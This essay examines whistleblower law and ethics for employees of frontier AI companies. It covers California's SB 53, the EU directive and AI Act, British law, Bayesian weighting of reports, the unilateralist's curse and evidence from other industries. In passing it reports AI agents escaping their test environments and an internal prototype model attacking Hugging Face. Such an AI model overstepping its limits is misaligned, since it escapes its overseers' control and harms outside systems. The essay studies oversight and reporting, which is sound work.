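Their last proposal is to add a sentence that expressly lists taking away equity as a form of retaliation. The bill already forbids discrimination in "post-employment" terms, which might include equity. But a company could argue that shares nobody can yet sell have no certain value, and a former employee might wait years for a judge to decide. The sentence would be easy for Congress to add and could matter more to many AI employees than double back pay. It should also list exclusion from share sales,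 which OpenAI has threatened.

LawAI would like California's law to guarantee confidentiality to people who report to the attorney general and to specify what makes an internal reporting process reasonable. Staff may not trust a process run by the company's lawyers or by an executive they want to report.

None of these changes would clearly help the engineer in San Francisco, because she still could not show that an untested model was dangerous. Legislators could solve her problem by protecting any report that a frontier developer has skipped, altered or concealed a test for catastrophic capabilities, whether or not the developer's policy required the test. She would then need evidence only about the test, which is what she knows most about. The rule would also produce some pointless reports, since companies sometimes have good reasons to drop a test, such as replacing it with a better one.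 An official could usually identify these reports by asking the company why it dropped the test.

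## What protection do Europe and the United Kingdom offer?

The engineer in San Francisco had a weak case because her company had broken no law and she could not show that its untested model was dangerous. She would probably have a stronger case in Paris or London. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to test the most capable models, so skipping a test is more likely to break the law there. British law protects reports of danger to even one person, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

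### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. An employee in Paris would therefore sue under French law, which may protect her more than the directive requires but not less.

The directive covers employees, freelancers, contractors' staff, directors, shareholders, trainees and volunteers, as well as former staff and job applicants. They must have learned of the breach through their work, but the breach can be another organisation's, so an external evaluator in Berlin who discovers that an AI company has hidden a test result could qualify. The contractors whom California leaves out could also qualify.

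To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the directive covers it. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a covered rule without breaking it. The directive also covers breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to, which matters if, for example, a model is due for release in two weeks.

She may report to her company or go straight to a public authority. Member states have to encourage people to try the company first if it can deal with the matter and they do not fear retaliation, but they cannot insist on it. She may also go public in any of three situations:

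1. She has told an authority, and it has taken no appropriate action by its deadline, which is normally three months.
2. She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
3. She has reasonable grounds to believe that telling an authority would expose her to retaliation or achieve little, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

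The second situation fits catastrophic risks best, but a court would have to decide whether a danger is imminent when it depends on what someone outside the company does with the model after its release.

Whoever receives a confidential report must not reveal the reporter's name, or any detail that would identify her, to anyone except the staff who handle reports, unless she agrees or the law requires it for an investigation or trial. This rule is hard to follow when very few people know about the problem. Member states decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. An anonymous reporter is still protected if her employer later identifies her.

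If her employer dismisses her, she has to prove only that she made a protected report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the report was the reason, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". In California she would first have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal.

The directive also makes it harder for an employer to win a case by citing a breach of confidentiality. An employee is not liable for disclosing secrets, including trade secrets, if she reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal a breach of the law. She is also not liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime. A company could not easily justify dismissing a biologist for emailing home the file that proved her case, though it could if the file had nothing to do with her report. No contract can waive these rights. They would have been little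 help to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, even in Europe, because a private discussion with an outside researcher is not a report to an authority or a public disclosure.

### How the AI Act fits in

The directive protects only reports about specified areas of EU law, so until recently it was no use to most AI safety staff. Article 87 of the AI Act added the act to those areas. It states that the directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*.

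This protection began on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act shortly before that date, changed neither Article 87 nor its starting date. It postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028, so an employee who reports a problem with such a system before then may have no breach to cite. It did not postpone the duties on companies that make general-purpose models.

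An employee in Europe who reported in June 2026 that AI agents were escaping their test environment would have been about five weeks too early for direct protection. To be protected, she would have had to connect her report to an area of law that was already covered, such as product safety or network security.

### Which dangers are breaches?

Article 55 of the AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must:

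- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate security.

An employee who knows of a skipped weapons evaluation, a concealed accident or badly protected model weights could therefore often report a breach. The act itself requires the evaluation, so reporting does not depend on what the company promised in its own safety framework, unlike in California.

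She would find it harder to report a bad decision. Suppose her company runs every test, finds that its model could help someone make a pathogen, adds some safeguards and releases the model. She may think the remaining risk is reckless, but the act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so the company can reply that it assessed and reduced the risk.

The largest uncertainty is whether the act covers models that a company has not released. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 mentions risks from development. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the act applies to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a prototype for internal use only, so the dispute concerns the kind of danger that outsiders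 are least likely to see.

Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers internal models, and this may help whistleblowers for now. The directive protects a person who reasonably believes that it covers her information, and it is hard to call that belief unreasonable while the disagreement continues. If a court decided that the act does not cover internal models, later whistleblowers could no longer rely on this argument.

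### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. It launched an anonymous reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool To Report AI Act Breaches*. Under the directive, people who report to an EU body such as this office have the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

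The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to a provider. They can write in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow the case and answer questions without giving their names. A separate complaints tool is open to the public, but Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that it is not anonymous and does not take complaints about duties for general-purpose models, such as those in Article 55.

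The office follows the usual European timetable of giving feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* adds that the office should say within 14 working days whether a matter is its responsibility. That is nearly three weeks, so someone who reports a skipped test shortly before a release could learn only after the release that she wrote to the wrong office.

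The office can demand documents from a provider and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $150 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

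AIWI points out that the office can assess a concern raised through the tool even if it does not amount to a breach of the law. But if the employer identifies the person who raised it, the directive protects her only if she had reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach, so she would be wise to state in her report which duty she thinks the company has broken.

No figures on the tool's use appear to be public. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that the Commission had learned of some AI incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This is weak evidence that few insiders use the tool, because Virkkunen would have had good reason not to mention a confidential tip, and she also said that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

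### British law

Britain has left the EU, so neither the directive nor Article 87 applies there. Its main protection comes from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which Parliament inserted into the Employment Rights Act 1996. As the government's guidance *Whistleblowing* explains, a worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and that it shows a listed kind of wrongdoing, past, present or likely. The original list has six items:

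1. a criminal offence;
2. a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
3. a miscarriage of justice;
4. danger to the health or safety of any individual;
5. damage to the environment;
6. deliberate concealment of any of these.

Parliament has since added sexual harassment. The fourth item matters most for catastrophic risk because it requires neither a breach of law nor a minimum number of victims.

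The word "likely" could still be an obstacle. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), which concerned the second item, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. Few AI safety researchers think any particular model will more probably than not cause a disaster. But the worker only has to believe that someone is likely to be endangered, and people can be endangered even if they probably won't be hurt, as children are by a loaded gun in a playground.

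The conditions become stricter the further a worker takes her information beyond her employer. If she tells her employer, she must meet only the basic tests. If she tells a "prescribed person", an outside body that the government has listed for a particular subject, she must also reasonably believe that her information is substantially true and that the matter falls within that subject. A disclosure to anyone else, including a journalist, must also be reasonable and not for personal gain. She must usually have raised the matter already, or have reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up, though the law relaxes this requirement for exceptionally serious failures.

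As of 2025, no prescribed person was responsible for frontier AI. The Information Commissioner covered data protection, and the Health and Safety Executive covered dangers to the public from people's work, which might just include dangers from AI agents running on a company's computers. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, was not a prescribed person. An engineer therefore had stronger protection for taking evidence to the Health and Safety Executive than to the AI Security Institute, even though the institute's officials were the most likely to understand it.

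Ministers could correct this without a new act of Parliament. The Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security firms, joined the list in 2026 through a statutory instrument, according to its *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place*. The main objection to adding the institute is that AI companies give it access voluntarily, and they might give less to a body that takes complaints from their staff. Another office could instead receive the reports and ask the institute for technical advice.

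A UK employment tribunal examines how the employer treated the worker, not whether her warning was right. In written evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness called employment law "a poor place for examination of these concerns". Several private members' bills have proposed a wider reform, an independent Office of the Whistleblower that would set standards, direct investigations and order redress. None had become law by the end of 2025.

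British workers also find it harder than EU workers to prove why they lost their jobs. In Britain, a dismissal is automatically unfair only if the report was the sole or principal reason for it. An engineer whose report contributed to her dismissal would lose this claim if a tribunal decided that the company dismissed her mainly for using an unapproved messaging app.

### The engineer in Paris and London

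Suppose the company in the earlier example also has safety engineers in Paris and London, and each complains that the company is running hundreds of agents on an untested model.

The engineer in Paris can argue that the company has breached Article 55 by failing to assess the model's risks during development. If the company plans to release the model soon without the test, she can also report a likely breach. France's main whistleblowing statute, Sapin II, covers threats to the general interest as well, and since 2022 the threat has not had to be serious. She would probably be safer reporting such a threat to a French authority, such as the Defender of Rights, than to the AI Office, whose role is to enforce the AI Act.

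The engineer in London would base her disclosure on danger to health or safety. Like her colleague in San Francisco, she has no test results to cite, but she does not have to argue that the danger could cause 50 casualties. If the previous model broke into other computer systems during tests, and those systems could have included a hospital's, she has a reasonable case. She should probably go to her employer first, because disclosures to an employer qualify for legal protection most easily.

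### When the employer is American

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. An employee who normally works in Paris can generally sue a foreign employer there, and she keeps the protection that French law guarantees her even if her contract chooses Californian law. British employment law normally covers people who work in Britain. It also protects workers who report breaches of foreign law, so the London engineer could be protected if she reported that her employer had broken California's SB 53.

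The directive still leaves some gaps. It requires an internal reporting channel only at companies with 50 or more workers, so a small Paris subsidiary may not have one. An American employer might also sue over trade secrets in the United States, where a judge would not have to apply the directive. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers reports to American officials and lawyers, so it would not cover a report to the AI Office.

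Most staff of the leading AI companies work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool to report a breach of the AI Act, but European employment law would not normally cover her if she were dismissed for it. California's general whistleblower statute would probably not help either, since it protects reports of breaches of American law. AIWI notes that some American staff may qualify for the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower protections, but they would have to report to the commission separately.

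## Can a warning be false, or do harm by being published?

California, the European Union and Britain all protect some people whose warnings turn out to be wrong, because the law requires only a reasonable belief. Wilson and colleagues want courts to read that test broadly, so that no potential catastrophe goes unreported, and accept that it will protect some people who were honestly mistaken. Critics can object that false warnings do damage, and that even a true warning can help someone do harm if it becomes public.

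False alarms do cause harm. A company may delay a useful product, and a manager who did nothing wrong may lose his reputation. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a course page for engineers, warns that unjustified whistleblowing may harm the organisation. For catastrophic risks, the worst harm may come later, if officials who have investigated several false alarms ignore a true one.

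### How much to believe one report

Suppose that 5% of model releases involve a serious hazard that the company is concealing. If there is one, the chance that an employee reports it is 40%. If there isn't, the chance that someone mistakenly reports one is 2%.

Out of 1,000 releases, 50 involve a concealed hazard, and 20 of those lead to a true report. The other 950 lead to 19 false reports. So 20 of the 39 reports are true, or about 51%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

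(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 51%

Concealed hazards are rare, so almost half the reports are false even though employees rarely raise false alarms. But a single report raises the probability of a hazard tenfold, which is ample reason to investigate.

If a second employee independently reports the same hazard, the probability rises to about 95%:

(0.05 × 0.40²) / (0.05 × 0.40² + 0.95 × 0.02²) ≈ 95%

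This calculation depends heavily on the two reports being independent. Suppose both employees heard the same rumour. Once the first has reported it, the chance that the second does too might be 60% if the hazard is real and 30% if it is not. The second report then raises the probability that the hazard is real from 51% to only about 68%. If the second employee knows only what the first told him, his report adds no evidence.

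People who have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistake if they share an outlook. Two safety researchers who expect every powerful model to be dangerous may misread an ambiguous log in the same way. A matching report from an engineer who thinks the safety team worries too much would be stronger evidence than the second researcher's report.

Silence is also evidence. If a second employee saw everything the first one saw and reported nothing, the probability that the hazard is real falls from 51% to about 39%. But if he is so afraid of retaliation that he would report a real hazard only 10% of the time, it falls only to about 49%. A company that punishes whistleblowers therefore can't expect its staff's silence to reassure outsiders.

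On the same figures, if legal protection doubled both true and false reports, officials would hear about 20 more real hazards and 19 more false ones, and each report would be as likely to be true as before. That seems worthwhile when the hazards could kill many people. If protection doubled only the false reports, just over a third of all reports would be true, and the critics would be right. Nobody has good data on which outcome is more likely at AI companies.

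### What makes a report checkable

An investigator who can check a report does not have to rely on these probabilities for long. The biologist who knows that her company skipped a weapons test can tell him the name of the test, the version of the model her colleagues tested, the dates of that test and of the model's retraining, and the system that holds the logs. He can then ask the company for a test result from after the retraining and see whether it produces one.

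Documents are usually better evidence than memories, but they can mislead. A genuine slide marked "biology test not repeated" may be out of date because the team ran the test the following week. Automatic computer logs are harder to fake, especially if the investigator gets them from the company's own systems rather than from the whistleblower's copy. Access to the model is better still, because an independent tester can repeat the test. The result may show that the warning was wrong, which another worried witness is unlikely to do.

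People often judge a warning by the motives of the person who gives it. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada's *The Sound of Silence* (2019) calls the line between a proper report and an exaggerated one "often thin and fuzzy", partly because people draw it by asking whether the whistleblower wanted to help others or himself. His motive does bear on whether he might be lying, but it matters much less once an investigator has the logs, because a genuine log is equally good evidence even if a resentful employee supplied it.

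### True but dangerous information

An information hazard is a risk that true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Employees of AI companies may have several kinds of hazardous information. A new model design could help a rival or a foreign government build something similar, and the article that led OpenAI to investigate its staff in September 2026 concerned a design. An unrepaired security weakness helps attackers, but usually only until the company fixes it, so delaying publication by a few weeks may remove most of the danger. Biological knowledge, such as a method for making a virus spread more easily, can't be patched and may stay dangerous for decades.

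An employee can often warn people without revealing the dangerous part. Wilson and colleagues point out that the result of a safety test may not be a trade secret even if the company's methods are. For example, the biologist could say that the model failed a test without publishing the answers it gave. This still carries some risk, because would-be attackers would learn which model to try, but it would help them far less than the answers would.

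Sometimes nobody can judge the warning without reading the answers. The biologist could then show them to a cleared official, someone the government has vetted to handle secrets. The official can consult an expert and lock the file away, and will probably go to prison if he deliberately leaks it. Showing him the file does little harm even if she has misjudged the danger, whereas nobody can take the file back once she puts it online.

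Wilson and colleagues cite an American rule on hazardous chemicals that already requires employers to make trade secrets available for accident investigations and safety audits, though employers may require a confidentiality agreement. They also say there are few examples of whistleblowers harming a company by publicly revealing its trade secrets. This is somewhat reassuring, but few past whistleblowers knew anything as dangerous as how to make a pathogen, and a single disclosure of that kind could do more harm than many careful disclosures prevent.

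Telling a government can also do harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which by this account set off Britain's own bomb project. He later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat. Similarly, an official who hears that an AI model can disable power grids may see it as a potential weapon as well as a danger.

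### The unilateralist's curse

Rotblat correctly assumed that other scientists could make the same discovery, and any of them could have decided to speak. Bostrom and colleagues argue that when any member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often, even if everyone in it means well. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose 20 employees know how a model helped to design a pathogen, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that publication would be beneficial, and would then publish. The chance that at least one of them does so is

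1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 64%

With five employees it would be about 23%, and with 100 it would be over 99%. The outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about publication, and the other 19 cannot undo it. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

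The arithmetic assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all 20 always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a wrongful publication would be only 5%. So a shared outlook makes a second report less convincing, but it also makes it less likely that one person will publish against everyone else's judgement.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". People who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They suggest three ways:

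1. The members of the group can share their evidence and reasoning. This may not settle the matter, and is no use if sharing the information is itself the danger.
2. Each person can allow for the curse. If the biologist would be the only one to publish, she should ask why everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, the errors in people's estimates are about as large as the real differences between good and bad ideas. Someone acting alone should go ahead whenever her estimate of the benefit is above zero, but each of four people should do so only if it is at least one standard deviation above zero.
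3. People can keep their own opinions but let the group decide, for example by following the law or holding a vote. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference the next February agreed on guidelines.

The sealed-report system that Ayres and Unkovic proposed could work in a similar way. If the intermediary published a document only when at least two of the 20 employees asked for it, the chance of wrongful publication would fall from 64% to about 26%.

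Many admired whistleblowers were not conformists, which is an obvious difficulty for this principle. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the study presumably thought that nobody should leak it, so he would have lost a vote among them. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support their principle.

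They give three replies. People may remember the successes of acting alone and forget the failures. The vote could include outsiders, who might have supported Ellsberg. And if people in the past were too obedient, the curse may have done some good by offsetting that obedience, but it would do harm wherever the obedience has weakened.

The second reply does not help much with AI secrets, because outsiders cannot vote on whether to publish a pathogen method unless somebody describes it to them. The third is better, but AI employees are already under great pressure to keep quiet, partly because of their contracts and unsold shares. Asking them to be more reluctant would probably suppress more good reports than bad ones.

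The principle is most convincing for publishing dangerous technical details, because one mistake is irreversible. It is much less convincing for a confidential report to an official. If each of the 20 employees had a 5% chance of sending him a mistaken report, he would have a 64% chance of receiving at least one, but it would lead to an investigation rather than a pandemic.

### When everyone waits

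Conversely, twenty employees may all agree that someone should report a hazard, while each hopes that another will do it.

Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that speaking would cost each employee half as much as she would suffer if nobody spoke. If she is the only one who knows, she speaks. If several people know and can't consult one another, each is tempted to wait. In the only stable outcome in which they all behave alike, the chance that nobody speaks is

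(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of people who know, *c* is the cost of speaking, and *b* is what each would suffer if everyone stayed silent. With two people the chance is 25%, and with 20 it is about 48%. More witnesses can therefore mean a greater chance of silence.

Real employees are less calculating than this, and some would speak out of duty whatever their colleagues did. But the formula shows why it helps to reduce what employees lose by speaking. If a confidential channel and legal protection cut that loss to a tenth of the harm, the chance that all 20 stayed silent would fall from 48% to about 9%. A company could also make one person responsible for reporting each kind of hazard, so that nobody could assume it was somebody else's job.

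Advising employees to be more cautious would reduce wrongful publication but make them more likely to wait too long. An easy, confidential way to report to an official helps with both problems, because employees have less reason to wait and their mistakes do less damage.

### When may an employee speak, and when must she?

Going public raises more ethical questions than any other route, according to Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a well-known answer, which Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes. An engineer or other employee of a large company may go public about a product's safety if:

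1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has told her superiors; and
3. she got no satisfaction from them and has tried every internal channel, including the board.

She has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. she has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and the company is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

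The philosopher Michael Davis thinks it is odd to base whistleblowers' duty on preventing harm, because they often lose a great deal and prevent nothing. He notes that they are usually deeply involved in the activity they reveal. An Oxford University Press teaching page, *Whistleblowing*, quotes his view that their obligation seems to "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, explains that on this account complicity is wrong in itself.

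The two theories give different advice about a very large but uncertain danger. Suppose the biologist's company is about to release its retrained model without repeating the weapons test. She thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will use the model to start a pandemic that kills a million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths, but there is a 99% chance that nothing will happen.

De George's first condition refers to harm that a product "will" do. Read literally, it would forbid her to go public, because the harm probably won't happen. It makes more sense to count a serious risk as a serious harm, since we would not tell an aircraft engineer to keep quiet about a 1% chance of a crash. The third condition may also be impossible to satisfy in time, because the board may not meet before the release. It seems reasonable to require only the internal steps she has time for.

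The conditions for a duty are harder to meet. She can document the skipped test but not the figure of 1%, and another biologist might say 0.01%. An impartial observer might still agree that the company should find out how large the risk is before it releases the model. The last condition is the hardest to meet. The disaster probably would not happen even if she stayed silent, so she cannot have strong evidence that speaking out would prevent it. At best she can show that publicity would make it less likely.

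On De George's account, then, she may go public but probably does not have to. This seems too lenient if going public would halve the risk and so save 5,000 lives on average. But she might lose her career over a disaster that never happens. Boot asks whether such personal risks put whistleblowing beyond the call of duty.

On Davis's account, her duty depends much less on her forecast. If she helped her colleagues design the old test that the company now cites as evidence that the new model is safe, her work is helping to mislead the public. She has a duty to correct this whether the chance of a pandemic is 1% or 0.01%. Davis's account also explains why she seems to have a stronger duty than a caterer who overheard the news, although either of them could call a journalist.

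But complicity requires wrongdoing. If the company had repeated the test, published the result honestly and concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable, she might merely disagree with her employer. She could argue that it is wrong to expose millions of people to that risk without their consent, but many of her colleagues would dispute this. She would then get no clearer answer from Davis's theory than from De George's.

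Neither theory would justify publishing the model's dangerous answers. The biologist would be risking the harm she wanted to prevent, and would be complicit in something worse than a skipped test. Delmas (2015) argues in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* that revealing state secrets can be justified if the whistleblower acts within suitable limits and exposes something the public ought to know. By that standard, the biologist could tell the public about the missing test and give the answers only to an official.

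Philosophers also disagree about how exceptional whistleblowing should be. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, distinguish theories that treat it as an extraordinary act of conscience from those that treat it as an ordinary duty of members to help their organisation correct itself. The second view suits a safety tester, whose job includes telling the safety board about a skipped test. Jing objects that this view depends on organisations already being open and working well. If executives have decided to put the schedule first, the tester may have to act on her conscience instead.

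### Can the recipients judge what they receive?

Confidential disclosure works only if the official who receives a report can respond sensibly. Wilson and colleagues say that government agencies lack qualified technical staff, and that Congress and Silicon Valley distrust each other. Bullock and Arnold, in comments on a draft of the California report, argue that handling warnings well may matter even more than protecting the people who give them. They expected that, by default, there would be no clear chain of command for processing warnings and passing them securely to decision-makers. Both groups wrote in the first half of 2025, before California passed SB 53 and the EU's AI Office opened its reporting tool, so agencies may be better prepared now.

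The expertise an official needs depends on the report. A lawyer in the California attorney general's office could find out whether a company ran a particular test before a particular date, but could not easily tell whether a model's advice on growing a virus goes beyond what is in a textbook. If he asks the company, its scientists may say the advice is harmless, and he would have no way to know whether they are right.

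Technical skill in reviewing reports matters most when an office receives more reports than it can investigate. Suppose an office receives the 39 reports from the earlier example, 20 of them true, and can investigate only ten. If it chooses at random, it will find about five real hazards. If a technical reviewer can discard 15 of the false reports without losing any true ones, the same ten investigations will find about eight.

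An agency could borrow experts from the government bodies that test AI models, or hire consultants. Many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for one of the companies or hope to, so the agency would have to check for conflicts of interest. It should find these experts in advance. Bullock and Arnold see "great option value" in preparing to handle warnings while the risks are still uncertain. If an agency started recruiting only when the biologist's report arrived, it would use up much of her two weeks.

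## What does the record of other industries show?

Officials in finance, medicine and aviation have handled insiders' warnings for decades. Researchers have studied who exposes fraud, what happens to them afterwards and whether paying them helps. Disasters are rare, so researchers have less evidence about them.

### Who exposes fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped cases that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. Further checks left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. For each, they read about 800 news articles to find out who had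 first exposed the problem.

The company's own management or board exposed 64 of the 216 frauds in the study. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Investors betting against the shares exposed 14.5%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, and auditors 10.5%. The true share for employees may be higher, because insiders may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists. The study leaves out frauds that nobody discovered.

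Of the 17 employee whistleblowers whose names became known, 82% said that their company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. People often quote this figure, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 57% and 96%.

The study also found that employees exposed a much larger share of frauds where rewards were available. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals fraud against the American government can sue on its behalf and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. These suits are most common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. However, the percentages imply that fewer than a dozen healthcare employees account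 for the result.

Legal protection seemed to have less effect. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected employees of public companies who reported fraud, but did not pay them. The share of fraud cases that employees exposed then fell from 18% to 13%. There were too few cases to show that protection discouraged anyone from reporting, but there is no sign that it helped.

### A better test of rewards

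Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, analyzed a far larger dataset of over 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012. They used three appeals-court decisions that increased what whistleblowers could expect to receive. Each decision bound only the courts in its own region, so the researchers could compare those courts with the rest of the country before and after the ruling.

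Higher rewards led to 6.9% more lawsuits. Government lawyers spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and a slightly larger share of cases ended in a settlement. This suggests the extra cases weren't worthless, since the lawyers would have dismissed worthless cases quickly. Employees were also no less likely to have raised the matter inside the company first. These results support the older study on the main point, that rewards draw out useful information as well as bad.

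They also support its finding on retaliation. The whistleblowers reported no retaliation in 21% of cases. Companies fired them in more than a third of cases and opened an internal investigation in 6%.

Longer-term outcomes are less bleak. Of 89 whistleblowers whose careers the researchers could follow, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52% moved to one at least as good as the old one. Even ten years later, whistleblowers' incomes were about 7–9% lower than those of similar colleagues, a loss of up to $6,500 a year, though this is a crude estimate based on the neighbourhoods where people lived. The expected reward of about $140,000 would cover that loss for more than 20 years, but this is an average, and whistleblowers whose cases fail get no reward.

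### Internal hotlines

Hotlines are harder to study because companies rarely publish hotline records. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) draws on nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies, obtained through a firm that provides whistleblowing systems.

*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of internal whistleblowing hotlines, roughly the gap between an average company and one with heavier use than five-sixths of the others, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less in settlements.

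This does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, because a well-run company may both encourage its staff to report problems and treat its customers fairly, and the fair treatment could explain why it is sued less. Busy hotlines were more common at profitable companies and less common at badly governed ones. Stubben and Welch reply that if misconduct were driving both reports and lawsuits, companies with busy hotlines should face more lawsuits, not fewer. That answers the idea that many reports mean a bad company well, but it does not rule out good management as the common cause.

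The safest conclusion is that a hotline that receives few reports is not reassuring. If one frontier AI company announced 200 reports in a year and another announced five, we should not assume that the second was safer.

### The SEC's award programme

Congress created the best-known American whistleblower reward programme in 2010. If someone voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the agency must pay them 10–30% of what it collects. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that reporting inside the company first can raise the percentage, while unreasonably delaying the report or taking part in the misconduct can lower it.

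*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports that the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in the year to September 2026. That was up from $60 million for 48 people the year before, but well below the $255 million the National Law Review reports for 2024. Awards since 2011 total more than $2.4 billion.

Whistleblowers' advocates complain that the SEC has become stingy with awards. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the agency denied all 24 claims it decided that quarter. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, also complained that the average award had fallen to a historic low, but this is hard to reconcile with the article's own figures. Awards of $88 million to 25 people average about $3.5 million each, compared with $1.3 million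 in 2025. Wang may have used a different measure.

A more basic weakness is that the award depends on what the agency collects. In 2025 it recognised that one whistleblower had helped its staff understand complicated transactions and saved them a lot of time, but it paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that the sanctions the agency obtained fell from $17.9 billion to $1.1 billion in a year. Even if every 2026 case had come from a whistleblower, the awards could not exceed about $330 million.

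The programme's staff also have to sort through many unhelpful tips. The agency received about 27,000 tips in 2025, and two people sent 12,000 of them.

### Workplace dangers

All of this evidence concerns money, but *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) studied tips about physical danger, for which the government pays no reward. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces, issued press releases about violations only if the penalty was above a certain amount. The study therefore compared counties where the agency had publicised a violation with counties in the same state where a violation had brought a smaller penalty and no publicity.

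After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15% for six months. The effect came mainly from releases that mentioned the agency's whistleblower programme and that newspapers covered, and it was concentrated in states with strong unions. Inspections rose by about 14%, and inspectors found more violations.

Heese and Leonelli also estimate that the 554 press releases prevented 144 injuries, but their published calculation gives that number only if injuries fell by 48%, which would be surprisingly large, and not by 0.48% as printed. Some employers may also have improved safety because the publicity frightened them, whether or not anyone sent a tip.

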